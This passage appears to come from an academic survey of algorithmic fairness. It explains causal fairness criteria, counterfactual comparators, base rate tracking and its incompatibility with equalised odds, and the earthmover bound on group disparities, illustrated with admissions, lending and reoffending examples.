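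Algorithms make such reasons easier to hide. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a company discovering that 90% of people with a certain car model, postcode and range of birth years have dark skin. The company could reject people with that combination without mentioning race. A learning algorithm might also find the combination without anyone at the company knowing about the connection. There would then be no intention to uncover, and a 90% link might be too loose to count as inextricable, so indirect discrimination would be the more likely claim.

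Weerts and colleagues warn that European judges have relied on intuition, and not always consistently, to decide what counts as inextricable. Their tests are meant to help claimants and developers spot warning signs, but a model that passes could still discriminate directly in some other way.

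## Causal versions of the two conditions

A complaint of sex discrimination is a claim about causes. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes, for instance, that American law forbids employers to take certain actions "because of" sex. Records of past decisions contain only frequencies, and different causes can produce the same frequencies. We therefore cannot tell from a table of admission rates whether a university meets either of Žliobaitė's conditions.

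In the earlier example of the unbiased university, 800 of 1,000 women apply to medicine and 800 of 1,000 men apply to computer science. Medicine admits 20% of applicants of each sex, and computer science admits 40%. A second university could have exactly the same records but stronger female applicants. In medicine, 25% of its female applicants and 20% of its male applicants meet the standard, and in computer science 50% of the women and 40% of the men do. This university admits every man who meets the standard but rejects one in five of the women who do, so its admission rates are the same as the unbiased university's.

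The unbiased university rejects nobody because of their sex, but the look-alike rejects 60 women because of theirs. An auditor who knows only each applicant's sex, department and result cannot tell the two universities apart. At both, the similar-treatment formula holds and the decomposition attributes the whole 12-point gap between men and women to department choice. Yet fair treatment would have reduced the gap at the look-alike to 6 points.

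Any observed gap is compatible with many combinations of bias and unrecorded ability, so the problem doesn't depend on the two cancelling exactly, which would be a coincidence. Recording more data doesn't always help. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) uses two scenarios from earlier work by Hardt, Price and Srebro to show that different causal structures can generate identical data, including the true outcome and the best possible prediction of it. In the first scenario, group membership affects the outcome only through a characteristic that counts as a legitimate reason. In the second, the best prediction uses group membership directly, together with another characteristic, and the legitimate-looking characteristic is just the sum of those two.

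### A diagram of the admissions process

A causal diagram states the assumptions that the frequencies leave open. For university admissions, it has three variables and three arrows:

sex → department → admission

sex → admission

The top line shows the indirect path, in which sex influences which department people apply to, and the department influences their chances. The arrow in the bottom line shows the direct path, which could represent an interviewer's prejudice, for example.

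With a diagram, one can ask what would happen if somebody changed one variable and left the other mechanisms alone. At the biased university, medicine admits 15% of women and 25% of men, and computer science admits 35% of women and 45% of men. Overall, the university admits 19% of women and 41% of men. If the interviewers treated women as they treat men, but women kept their own choice of department, 29% of women would get in (0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 45%). Shingaki and Kuroki call this 10-point increase the natural direct effect. The remaining 12 points of the gap are the natural indirect effect, which would disappear only if women also chose departments as men do. For other characteristics, the gap can have a third, spurious part, due to a common cause of group membership and the outcome.

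These are the same 10 and 12 points that the decomposition gave, because the example has no unrecorded differences in ability. At the look-alike university, the decomposition would give the wrong answer.

### Resolving and proxy variables

Kilbertus and colleagues label variables to mark which influences are acceptable, because the diagram alone doesn't show this. A resolving variable is one that the protected characteristic influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. It is the causal counterpart of an explanatory characteristic. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if any path of arrows leads from the protected characteristic to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. If department is a resolving variable, the path from sex through department is acceptable, but the direct arrow from sex is not.

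The justified-difference condition thus becomes a rule that sex may affect predictions only along accepted paths. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptical view, because every path is suspect until somebody justifies it. Under their alternative, the benevolent view, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a variable that somebody has labelled a proxy. Suppose that sex also influences what applicants write in their essays, and nobody has justified that path or labelled the essays a proxy. Only the benevolent view permits this influence, so the choice of view determines whether someone must argue for allowing a path or for forbidding it.

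Removing a proxy's influence takes more than deleting the proxy from the model's inputs. Suppose the university treats department as a proxy and predicts success from a test mark. Computer science sets an easier test, which adds 8 points to its applicants' marks, and men score 5 points higher for other reasons. A model that doesn't use department as an input is still affected by the 8 points because they are part of the mark. To remove them, the model needs department as an input so that it can subtract 8 from every computer science applicant's mark. In general, if a mark X contains β times the proxy P, the corrected prediction depends on X − βP.

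The adjustment should subtract the department's effect, which may differ from the observed gap between departments. Here the observed gap is 11 points, because men make up 80% of computer science applicants and 20% of medicine applicants. Subtracting 11 would penalise computer science applicants by 3 points.

If the university instead accepts the influence of department but not the men's extra 5 points, it has to subtract 5 from each man's mark. The model then needs sex as an input, which Žliobaitė does not allow in a finished model. A man and a woman with the same mark in the same department would also get different predictions, so this correction fails the twin test in its original form.

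### Counterfactual fairness as a causal twin test

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a twin test in which the twin has lived a different life. A prediction is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with all the consequences of that change. For someone with characteristics X = x and S = s, and for every other group s′, it requires

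P(ŷ(S←s) = y | X = x, S = s) = P(ŷ(S←s′) = y | X = x, S = s),

where ŷ(S←s′) is the prediction the person would have received if S had been s′.

Ines applied to medicine at the unbiased university. A model that looks only at department gives her a 20% chance of admission. To compute the chance it would have given her as a man, we need an equation for how people choose departments. Suppose everyone has a leaning u, spread evenly between 0 and 1 and unrelated to sex. Women choose medicine if u is below 0.8, and men choose it if u is below 0.2. The calculation has three steps.

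1. **Abduction** infers the background factors from the file. Ines chose medicine, so her u is somewhere between 0 and 0.8.
2. **Action** changes her sex to male and leaves u as it was.
3. **Prediction** recalculates everything that depends on sex. A man with u in that range chooses medicine only if u is below 0.2, which has a probability of one in four. Otherwise he chooses computer science. His chance of admission is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 40% = 35%.

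Since 35% and 20% differ, the model is unfair to Ines. The original twin test does not detect this unfairness because it compares her with a man who also applied to medicine.

The simplest way to satisfy the criterion is to use only variables that the protected characteristic does not influence. Most datasets have few of these, so Kusner and colleagues estimate the background factors instead. In data on 21,790 American law students, they predicted each student's college grades and admission test score from race and sex, and kept only the differences between the actual and predicted results. Predicting first-year law grades from these differences gave a typical error of 0.918, compared with 0.894 for a model that used the original grades and scores without race or sex, and 0.873 for one that used them with race and sex. The loss of accuracy is small, but the method is fair only if the assumed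 equations are right.

When the recorded data determine the background factors exactly, a model that uses only those factors also satisfies statistical parity. The causal twin test can therefore require equal average predictions for men and women, which the original test never does.

Kusner and colleagues also describe a version that exempts some paths. If the applicant's choice of department is acceptable, the calculation keeps Ines in medicine and changes her sex only where it affects the decision directly. Her chance at the unbiased university is then 20% as a woman or as a man, so the model is fair to her. At the biased university it would be 15% as a woman and 25% as a man. Kusner and colleagues would exempt the department if the applicant controls that choice. Bickel and colleagues would have disputed that this was true at Berkeley, since they thought upbringing had pushed women towards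 the crowded fields.

### Exempt and non-exempt influence

Labelling paths gives a yes-or-no verdict, but a regulator may also want to know how much unacceptable influence there is. Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Quantification of Discrimination with Exempt Features*, divide the total influence of a protected characteristic into an exempt part, which critical features such as seniority can account for, and a non-exempt remainder. They wanted a measure of the remainder to have four properties:

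- It is zero if every feature is exempt.
- It is above zero if the prediction reveals something about group membership that the exempt features do not.
- It can detect influence that group averages hide, but it is zero if group membership and the prediction are unrelated once the exempt features are known.
- It is zero if changing a person's group would never change the prediction.

Their example of hidden influence is an advertisement for expensive housing. The advertiser shows it to white people with incomes above a threshold and to Black people with incomes below it. If half of each group is above the threshold, half of each group sees the advertisement, and statistical parity holds. But at any given income, race determines whether a person sees it, and the Black people who see it cannot afford the housing.

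Dutta and colleagues found a measure with all four properties, but it requires a causal model. They also proved that no measure calculated from observed frequencies alone can have all four. One practical substitute is conditional mutual information, which measures how much the prediction reveals about group membership among people with the same exempt features. It detects the advertisement but can also raise false alarms. Suppose only very able women apply to computer science, while men of all abilities do, and a model ranks applicants purely by ability. Sex has no influence on the ranking, yet a high rank among computer science applicants suggests that the applicant is a woman, so the conditional mutual information is above zero.

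### Removing direct influence without moving it to a proxy

Another difficulty is that exempting a path does not limit how much influence it may carry. As the section on explained differences showed, a model trained on the biased university's records without the sex column learns admission rates of 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science. Sex affects its predictions only through department. If department is a resolving variable, the model passes, even though the department rates reflect part of the interviewers' bias.

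Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, call this induced discrimination and object that most work on fair paths ignores it. They propose removing the influence of the protected characteristic while keeping every other feature's influence at its original level. One of their methods first trains a model on all the features, including sex. It then uses the model to make two predictions for each applicant, one as a woman and one as a man, and averages them, weighted by each sex's share of the population. At the biased university, this gives averaged rates of 20% and 40%, which match both the decomposition and the unbiased university. The finished model doesn't need an applicant's sex as an input.

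Treating everyone as a man would also remove the direct influence, but it would admit 25% and 45%, or 700 people instead of 600. Grabowicz and colleagues criticise causal methods that rely on such a reference group because the choice of group is arbitrary and can reduce accuracy. Their method preserves the influence that the other features had on the original decisions, so if the university had set a higher standard for medicine because women were applying, the averaged model would keep that higher standard.

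### Two comparators for a refused applicant

Courts and auditors often test a complaint by comparing the complainant with a real or imagined person from the other group, called a comparator. Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, distinguish two ways of choosing one. The *ceteris paribus* comparator has the complainant's file with only the protected characteristic changed. The *mutatis mutandis* comparator has the file the complainant would have had as a member of the other group.

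In their example, a university refuses tenure to Clara, a mother who has published 12 papers. It also refused Mike, who has 12 papers, but granted tenure to Vincent, who has 18. If Mike is the comparator, her complaint fails. If she would have published 18 papers had she not been a mother, Vincent is the comparator and her complaint succeeds.

They also used the law school data, with a simulated admission rule that adds 60% of an applicant's college grade average to 40% of the test score and requires a total of about 20.8. In these data, being a woman raises the grade average by an estimated 0.13 and lowers the test score by 0.61. One example applicant is a woman with a grade average of 3.8 and a test score of 46.

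| | Grade average | Test score | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her file | 3.80 | 46.00 | 20.68 | Refused |
| Same file, sex changed | 3.80 | 46.00 | 20.68 | Refused |
| Her file as a man | 3.67 | 46.61 | 20.85 | Admitted |

The adjustment adds only 0.17 points for a woman, but by the same estimates it adds almost 2 points for a non-white applicant. Álvarez and Ruggieri compared each complainant with 50 neighbours from each group. They found 61 possible race discrimination cases when they searched around the actual file and 337 when they searched around the adjusted one. For sex, the number rose only from 229 to 253, and with 25 neighbours it fell slightly.

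The simulated rule uses only the two marks, so changing only the race in a file would never change the decision. The 61 cases must therefore come from neighbours whose marks were close but not identical.

Álvarez and Ruggieri do not consider either comparator wrong. The choice depends partly on what the complainant wants to prove. If Clara would have got tenure as a man, she lacks tenure because she is a woman, but this may be partly due to how her household divides childcare. The same-file comparator is better evidence that the university itself treated her worse. It is poor evidence that the rule is harmless, because it takes the 12 papers as given.

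### The objection that sex is not a separable cause

All these methods assume modularity, which means that one can change sex in the diagram without changing the other mechanisms. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this assumption misrepresents what sex is. In their view, the fact that more men than women apply to mathematics is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society, rather than an effect of a separate trait called sex.

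Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this with religion. Belief in the resurrection is part of what Catholicism is, not an effect of being Catholic in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock. A modular diagram implies that all Catholics could replace Sunday Mass with a Saturday synagogue service while "Catholic" kept its meaning and its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic may never attend Mass, but they claim that the category would change if no Catholics attended.

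Their other argument is about why discrimination is wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is being irrational and unkind, but this is not like rejecting women, because earlobes have no social significance. If people with attached earlobes were steered away from mathematics and treated as unsuited to it, rejecting them would be discrimination. So acting on sex is a distinctive wrong because of the social patterns that a causal diagram separates from sex as its "effects". Measuring a direct effect of sex without those patterns leaves out the reason the effect matters.

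Kusner and colleagues reply that changing someone's race or sex in a model is shorthand for many narrower changes, some of which are feasible, such as changing the name on a job application. Kilbertus and colleagues likewise prefer to intervene on proxies such as names. These replies make the experiments meaningful, but they also imply that each experiment changes only one aspect of race or sex.

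The adjusted comparator is meant to answer Kohler-Hausmann, who argued in 2019 that a white person whose file is identical to a Black person's is not the Black person's true counterpart. Using it means no longer treating the file as independent of race. But the adjustment is calculated from a modular diagram, so the objection to modularity remains unanswered.

The most developed reply, Leavitt's *Which Effect of Race?* (2026), rejects an assumption both sides had shared, that a causal effect must hold everything else equal. A decision-maker can encounter a file from a Black person or a file from a white person, and the difference in response is a causal effect even if the files also differ in other ways. Researchers can compare identical files, files typical of each group, or files that share some features and differ in others. In a study of police violence, for example, they might hold constant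 whether a civilian carried a weapon but let dress and neighbourhood vary with race.

One experiment can provide all of these comparisons if it randomly assigns who sees which file. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on how Hispanic voters judge candidates. The voters showed no detectable preference for Hispanic candidates when all other traits were equal, but they showed a clear preference for them when those traits varied as they typically do between groups.

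This answers the claim that causal methods cannot study race as a social category. It also suggests that the objection about meaning is weaker against comparisons of individual applications. If one application to mathematics came from a woman instead of a man, mathematics would still mean the same thing in society, so comparing the two files need not change the categories. The objection is stronger against questions about a whole population, such as how the university would treat women if men and women had always applied to mathematics equally often. In that world, being a woman might also mean something different to the admissions officers.

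### Verdicts that depend on untestable equations

People who accept the same diagram can still reach different verdicts, because a diagram is compatible with many equations. Ines's calculation assumed that men choose medicine if their leaning u is below 0.2. If they instead chose it when u is above 0.8, 20% of men would still choose medicine, and the records would look the same. Even an experiment that assigned sex at random, if that were possible, would not show which equation is right, since nobody could observe the same person's choice both as a woman and as a man.

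Under the new equation, Ines would certainly have chosen computer science as a man, and her chance would have been 40% instead of 35%. The model is therefore unfair to her under both equations. Maya, a woman who applied to computer science, has a 40% chance and a u above 0.8. Under the original equation, she would also have chosen computer science as a man, so the model is fair to her. Under the new one, she would have chosen medicine as a man and had a 20% chance, so the model violates counterfactual fairness in her favour.

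Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such equations are "in general unfalsifiable" and should count as provisional conjectures. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that applying the criterion requires first choosing which alternative worlds to consider. One precaution is to require a model to be approximately fair under several competing sets of equations. An auditor can also calculate the range of answers across all equations that fit the diagram and the records. Ines's chance as a man would be between 35% and 40%, and Maya's would be between 20% and 40%. The auditor can therefore report that the model is unfair to Ines but can't reach a verdict about Maya.

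According to *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), these ranges and verdicts about resolving and proxy variables all depend on the diagram being right. That is a fairly safe assumption for sex and department, because hardly anything influences both an applicant's sex and her choice of department. It is less safe for race and address, because both depend on who a person's parents were, and the parents' race affected where they could live. An auditor of the redlining bank would have to decide whether a white applicant's imagined non-white counterpart has different parents, a different childhood neighbourhood or only a different current address, and the choice could change the verdict.

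## Base rates as the measure of a justified difference

An auditor can avoid untestable causal equations by counting how often the predicted outcome occurs in each group. Eva proposed a criterion of this kind, base rate tracking, in 2022. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the predicted trait, such as defaulting on a loan. A risk score is a model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of one person's chance of having that trait. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates:

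m(A) − m(B) = b(A) − b(B),

where m is a group's average score and b its base rate. Žliobaitė left the justified amount of a group difference unspecified, and this criterion gives it a definite value. On Eva's account, a model may treat groups differently only in proportion to how much they differ in the relevant behaviour.

### A ceiling and a floor

In 2024, Eva split the criterion into two requirements. The ceiling requires the gap in average scores to be no larger than the gap in base rates, and the floor requires it to be no smaller. If the base rates are 30% in group A and 20% in group B, the ceiling limits the gap in average scores to at most 10 percentage points, and the floor requires at least 10.

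| Average score, A | Average score, B | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Breaks the ceiling |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 | Breaks the floor |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | Meets both |

The model in the last row satisfies base rate tracking even though it overstates both groups' risk by 5 percentage points. Like the Lipschitz condition, base rate tracking allows a developer to add the same amount to everyone's score.

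The ceiling is the Lipschitz condition applied to groups instead of individuals. The gap in average scores replaces D, and the gap in base rates replaces the distance d. Eva thinks there is no principled way to measure the distance between individuals, and sees avoiding this problem as the main advantage of comparing groups.

The floor corresponds to an inverse Lipschitz condition for individuals,

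D(M(x), M(y)) ≥ d(x, y),

under which dissimilar people must get dissimilar predictions. Eva finds this at least as compelling as similar treatment for similar people. If women reoffend much less often than men, a model that predicts similar rates for both is unfair to women.

It is often impossible to meet both conditions for individuals. Suppose three applicants are each 0.3 away from the other two. If the second and third applicants' chances of a loan both differ from the first's by 0.3, they differ from each other by 0 or 0.6, not 0.3. This problem does not arise for groups, because their base rates all lie on one scale.

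The direction of the gap matters too. Scores averaging 0.20 for A and 0.30 for B would have a gap of the right size but rank the groups in the wrong order. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) excludes such cases by requiring every group's average score to differ from its base rate by the same amount and in the same direction.

Žliobaitė's verbal condition sets a maximum for the difference in predictions between groups. The example of women's reoffending is a reason to set a minimum as well, at least when the base rates are accurate.

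Eva leaves open whether to compare differences or ratios. Average scores of 0.45 and 0.30 have the same ratio as base rates of 30% and 20%, but the scores differ by 15 points and the base rates by 10.

### Calibration and equalised odds

Calibration within groups implies base rate tracking. Suppose half of group A has a score of 0.5 and the other half a score of 0.1. If the scores are calibrated, 50% of the first half and 10% of the second have the trait, so the base rate is 30%, which is also the average score. In general,

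b(A) = Σₚ p · (share of A with score p) = m(A).

When every group's average score equals its base rate, the gap between groups' average scores must equal the gap between their base rates. The reverse does not hold, since the scores of 0.35 and 0.25 in the table have the right gap but cannot be calibrated.

In 2022, Eva described calibration and base rate tracking as logically independent, but he was using a weaker version of calibration, which requires only that people with any given score have the trait equally often in every group. COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, meets that weaker version. *Reevaluating COMPAS* nevertheless finds significant deviations from base rate tracking between ethnic groups on all four of its measures.

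A model can also meet both criteria by giving everyone in A a score of 0.30 and everyone in B a score of 0.20. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but they depend only on group membership, so the model fails the twin test.

Stewart and colleagues prove that base rate tracking is incompatible with equalised odds unless the base rates are equal or the model makes no errors. The result also holds for the ratio version. A formula proved by McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, helps to explain the conflict. Suppose a model flags a share t of the people who have the trait and a share f of those who do not, and that t and f are the same in both groups. The share of group A that it flags is

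m(A) = t · b(A) + f · (1 − b(A)).

Subtracting the same expression for B gives

m(A) − m(B) = (t − f) · (b(A) − b(B)).

If the true positive rate t is 80% and the false positive rate f is 10% in both groups, the model flags 31% of A and 24% of B. The 10-point gap in base rates becomes a 7-point gap in flagging rates. Equalised odds narrows the gap for any model that is better than chance but imperfect, because t − f is then between 0 and 1.

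Such a model satisfies the ceiling but not the floor, so only the floor conflicts with equalised odds. Someone who accepts only Žliobaitė's verbal condition can therefore demand equalised odds as well.

Other criteria use base rates more loosely. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose "Spanning", which requires only that a group's base rate lie somewhere between its lowest and highest scores. Spanning is compatible with equalised odds, but they acknowledge that it is weak on its own. A group with a base rate of 0.2 would satisfy it if one member had a score of 0.1 and everyone else had a score of 0.9.

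*Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) treats a gap in false positive rates as justified up to λ times the gap in base rates. With λ at 0.5, a 10-point gap in base rates would justify a gap of up to 5 points in false positive rates. Setting λ to 0 requires equal false positive rates, while a very large λ lets even a small difference in base rates justify almost any gap. In the paper's experiments, the method detected bias best at intermediate values of λ.

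### Equal records with unequal base rates

The decomposition into explained and unexplained parts compares groups by their members' characteristics, whereas base rate tracking compares them by how often the outcome occurs. The two methods can give completely different results. Suppose a court wants to predict reoffending among 100 men and 100 women, and half of each sex have earlier convictions. The table shows how many reoffend.

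| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier convictions | 40% | 28% | 34% |
| No earlier convictions | 20% | 12% | 16% |
| Everyone | 30% | 20% | 25% |

A model that uses only convictions gives scores of 0.34 and 0.16, which average 0.25 for both sexes. If convictions are the explanatory characteristic, they explain no gap between the sexes and the model creates none, so it passes. It also passes the twin test. But base rate tracking requires a 10-point gap, so the model's gap of zero is below the minimum.

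No other score based only on convictions can meet the floor, because men and women have the same mix of records. A model could meet it only by using people's sex, or something that reveals it, and scoring a man higher than a woman with an identical record.

Eva's argument favours the women, whose risk the first model overstates by 5 points on average, but the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Manhart* favours the men, since a true generalisation about a group is not enough reason to treat one of its members worse. Better data can sometimes settle the matter. If women reoffend less because more of them have jobs, a model that includes employment could bring its predictions closer to the base rates without using sex. If nobody can find such a characteristic, the court has to choose between the two standards.

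Conversely, a gap in scores can have an explanation and still exceed the ceiling. Suppose one group earns less than another but defaults equally often because relatives help with repayments. Income might explain a gap, but the ceiling would be zero.

### Six discriminatory practices

Dwork and colleagues listed six practices they wanted the Lipschitz condition to prevent. Eva compared how well this condition and the base rate ceiling detect each one.

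- **Explicit discrimination** gives worse outcomes to people because they belong to a protected group. The Lipschitz condition detects this if the metric treats members and non-members as similar, and the ceiling detects it if their base rates are similar.
- **Redundant encoding** replaces the explicit test with an equivalent one. A person's online friendships, for example, may reveal their sexual orientation. Both criteria look only at predictions, so Eva expects them to perform as they do against explicit discrimination.
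- **Redlining** uses the neighbourhood as the substitute.
- **Cutting off a segment of the population** is a more general version of redlining, in which the protected group is over-represented among the excluded people but need not be a majority of them.
- **A self-fulfilling prophecy** gives a group a bad record through the deliberate choice of its poorly qualified members. A less malicious lender might do the same damage by choosing members at random.
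- **Reverse tokenism** means rejecting an obviously well-qualified person from outside the protected group, so that the lender can point to that person when a member of the group complains.

Eva reports that base rate tracking can identify redlining in realistic cases. In the example of the redlining bank, about 69% of white applicants and 63% of non-white applicants would repay. If the bank used its approval chances of 60% and 20% as scores for repayment, the average scores would be 0.53 and 0.24. That gap of 28 points is far above the ceiling of 6 points set by the difference in repayment rates, so the auditor can identify the redlining without deciding whether an address is a legitimate reason.

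But the bank could score addresses accurately, at 0.70 in the north and 0.62 in the south. Each racial group's average score would then equal its base rate. With a cut-off of 0.65, the bank would approve everyone in the north and nobody in the south, which amounts to 82% of white applicants and 11% of non-white applicants. Base rate tracking detects scores that exaggerate the difference between groups, but it permits the use of an accurate proxy such as address.

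Group averages also miss the last two practices on the list. If a lender swaps the scores of a well-qualified and a poorly qualified member of the same group, the group's average stays the same. Raising one token applicant's risk score from 0.1 to 0.9 changes the average of a group of 1,000 by only 0.0008. The Lipschitz condition can detect both practices, because both give very different scores to people with similar qualifications.

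Eva has three replies. The first is that the Lipschitz condition's success means little without a principled metric. This claim is too strong, since a regulator can see that two applicants with nearly identical records are alike without having a complete metric.

Another reply is that swapping scores wrongs an individual but not the group, because one member gains what another loses. If the swap is part of a plan to damage the group's reputation, the wrong is in the lender's intentions, which no statistical criterion can detect. This is right about the first stage of the plan, but the damaged record can later raise the group's measured base rate. Suppose 20% of a group would default, but the lender accepts only its riskiest members, of whom 40% default. An auditor who relied on the lender's records would then allow the group's average risk score to be 20 points higher than its true default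 rate justifies.

Finally, Eva recommends combining the ceiling with other group criteria, such as equal error rates or calibration. This works well against large-scale manipulation, because a lender that swaps many scores will noticeably change its error rates for that group. But a single token rejection would hardly affect the error rates either. Anyone who wants the floor also can't combine it with equalised odds, because the two are incompatible. And adding strict calibration makes base rate tracking redundant.

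### Unjust and mismeasured base rates

The main objection to base rate tracking is that the base rates may result from injustice. This can happen because the records are wrong or because past discrimination has changed how people really live.

Records of reoffending usually contain only the offences that the police detect. McNamara notes that profiling particular populations can distort trends in reoffending. Suppose 30% of each group reoffends, but the police catch every reoffender in A and only two-thirds of those in B. The recorded rates are then 30% and 20%. Judged by these rates, a model that correctly gives both groups the same average score would violate the floor, so an auditor who trusted the records would demand a higher average for A. The ceiling is less harmful here because it permits the false gap without requiring it. Eva's criterion concerns actual base rates, so the error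 comes from the records, but the auditor may have no other data.

Eva distinguishes a fair prediction from a fair decision in cases where a group difference is real but unjust. A model might fairly give higher risk scores to members of a disadvantaged group, while the people who use the scores give that group preferential treatment. Two applicants with the same score could then receive different decisions. Hinsch likewise separates the fairness of a procedure from questions of distributive justice.

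The distinction is useful because an accurate score and a decision based on it can have very different effects. If the redlining bank scored high earners at 0.9 and low earners at 0.5, the racial gap in average scores would be 6 points, the same as the gap in base rates. Approving only high earners would produce a 14-point gap in loans. The scores can satisfy base rate tracking whether or not it is fair to use them this way.

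But the distinction leaves the harder part of the problem to the decision-maker. Approving one person and refusing another with the same score because of race may itself be direct discrimination. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach also doubt that predictions can be fair on their own under structural injustice. They argue that algorithmic systems alone cannot capture which cases are relevantly similar, and that procedural justice therefore requires human deliberation.

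Eva adds that the Lipschitz condition handles unjust base rates no better. If group membership predicts the outcome, members and non-members will probably be dissimilar under a metric built from predictive characteristics. This objection is fair against such metrics, but a regulator who sets the metric on moral grounds can exclude characteristics that reflect the effects of past injustice.

### Which group a person belongs to

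Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, mainly disputes the claim that calibrated scores mean the same thing for people from different groups, but extends the argument to base rate tracking. Everyone belongs to many groups with different base rates, and belonging to a group does not make its rate the individual's probability. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right group the reference class problem. A Black loan applicant may also be a woman, 35 years old and a homeowner, and the default rate may differ across these groups and their combinations.

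Eva argues that it is unfair to treat white applicants as much less likely to default than Black applicants if their default rates are similar. Hu reads this as a claim about how to treat individual applicants, which assumes without argument that race is the right reference class. If Eva's claim is only about groups, Hu thinks the criterion has much less moral force, because people, not groups, receive the scores.

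Eva's 2024 article supports the second reading, since it describes the ceiling as a test of whether one group suffers in comparison with another. Such a test can reveal a systematic bias, but passing it gives an individual little assurance. Hu illustrates this with Eva's own example of a model that rates drivers' risk. Among drivers with a score of 5%, the actual rate is 3.75% for young drivers and 2.5% for old ones, so the model overstates risk more for old drivers. At a score of 10%, the error favours old drivers. Eva considers the model fair to both age groups because the errors offset each other. Hu replies that the model still treats an old driver with good credit unfairly compared with a young driver with good credit, however lenient it is towards old drivers with bad credit.

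Applying the criterion to every possible group would prevent errors from cancelling out, but it would be too strict. Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, proves that only a perfect predictor can track base rates under every way of dividing a population that includes people with and without the trait. One such division makes each person a group of one. A person with the trait then has a base rate of 1, so their score can't be too high, while a person without it has a base rate of 0, so their score can't be too low. The criterion requires all scores to deviate from the base rates by the same amount and in the same direction, which is possible only if every deviation is zero.

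The ratio version is more lenient. If at least two people have the trait, it allows any model that gives 0 to everyone without the trait and one common score, which can also be 0, to everyone with it. Stewart thinks this favours comparing differences, though not decisively.

Eva would apply base rate tracking only to groups that matter for social, political, economic or historical reasons. Choosing these groups requires the kind of moral judgement he hoped to avoid by giving up similarity metrics. The choice also affects people outside the chosen groups. Stewart points out that rural residents seldom appear in non-discrimination clauses, yet a significant bias against them would still matter morally.

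## Conflict between similar treatment and equal outcomes for groups

Many fairness methods aim for statistical parity, meaning equal rates of favourable predictions across groups. Neither of Žliobaitė's conditions requires this. Dwork and colleagues saw some appeal in parity but used three cases to argue that a model can achieve it and still treat individuals badly.

In the first case, a firm makes an honest mistake. Suppose the most talented minority students study engineering and the less talented study finance, while the majority does the reverse. The firm knows only the majority's habits, so it looks for talent among finance graduates. It can hire the same share of both groups and still choose the less talented minority students over the most talented, because it ignores group membership.

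Parity also permits the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a firm deliberately picks a minority's unqualified members. A milder version apparently happens in recruitment when auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates but nobody checks that it invites the strongest ones.

The last case is possible because parity for a group does not guarantee parity for its subgroups. Suppose a tenth of a firm's HIV-positive customers have AIDS, and the firm puts every customer with AIDS in one category, together with a random tenth of its HIV-negative customers. HIV-positive and HIV-negative customers are equally likely to be in that category, so parity holds. If the firm then refuses to serve the category, it excludes every customer with AIDS and loses only a tenth of its HIV-negative customers.

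These cases show that parity is not enough for fairness, but they do not show that parity conflicts with similar treatment. A regulator could require both. Whether a useful model can satisfy both depends on how far apart the groups are under the similarity metric.

### The earthmover theorem

Dwork and colleagues calculated the largest gap between two groups that the Lipschitz condition allows. Picture each group as a pile of earth spread over the different kinds of people, with both piles weighing the same. The earthmover distance is the least work that turns one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels:

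d_EM(S, T) = min Σ h(x, y) · d(x, y).

Here h(x, y) is the share of the pile that moves from people of kind x to people of kind y. The shares leaving each x must add up to x's share of S, and the shares arriving at each y must add up to y's share of T.

If no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest gap in approval rates that a Lipschitz classifier can create between S and T is d_EM(S, T).

Suppose group S has 100 people and group T has 900. In each group, 90 people have low credit scores and the rest have high scores, so 90% of S has low scores but only 10% of T does. Two people are at distance 0 if their scores are both low or both high. Making the distribution of scores in S match that in T requires moving 80% of S from low to high.

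If low and high scorers are at distance 1, the work is 0.8, so the gap can reach 80 percentage points. A lender creates that gap by approving only high scorers, who make up 10% of S and 90% of T. If the distance is 0.3, the work is 0.24 and the gap is at most 24 points. The lender could then approve 60% of low scorers and 90% of high scorers, or 63% of S and 87% of T.

The gap can't be larger than the earthmover distance, which is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing members of S with members of T. In that pairing, the chances of the two people in a pair differ by no more than the distance between them, so the group averages differ by no more than the average distance. The proof that some classifier reaches this limit uses linear programming, in which finding the most biased classifier and finding the pairing with the smallest average distance are two forms of the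 same problem.

The theorem measures differences in treatment by total variation. Under the stricter relative distance, the earthmover distance is only an upper limit, and Dwork and colleagues left the exact value open. In this example, a relative distance of 0.3 would allow a gap of about 12 points instead of 24.

Similar treatment therefore produces near-parity by itself when the groups are close under the metric. When they are far apart, requiring both similar treatment and parity severely restricts how decisions can be made. In the example, the gap between the groups is always 0.8 times the difference between high and low scorers' chances, so the lender can eliminate it only by ignoring credit scores altogether.

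Omitting parity also leaves room for discrimination. At distance 1, a lender hostile to S could replace its ordinary offer to low scorers with a message designed to drive them away. The lender would lose 90% of S and only 10% of T without violating the Lipschitz condition.

### Parity between groups, similar treatment within them

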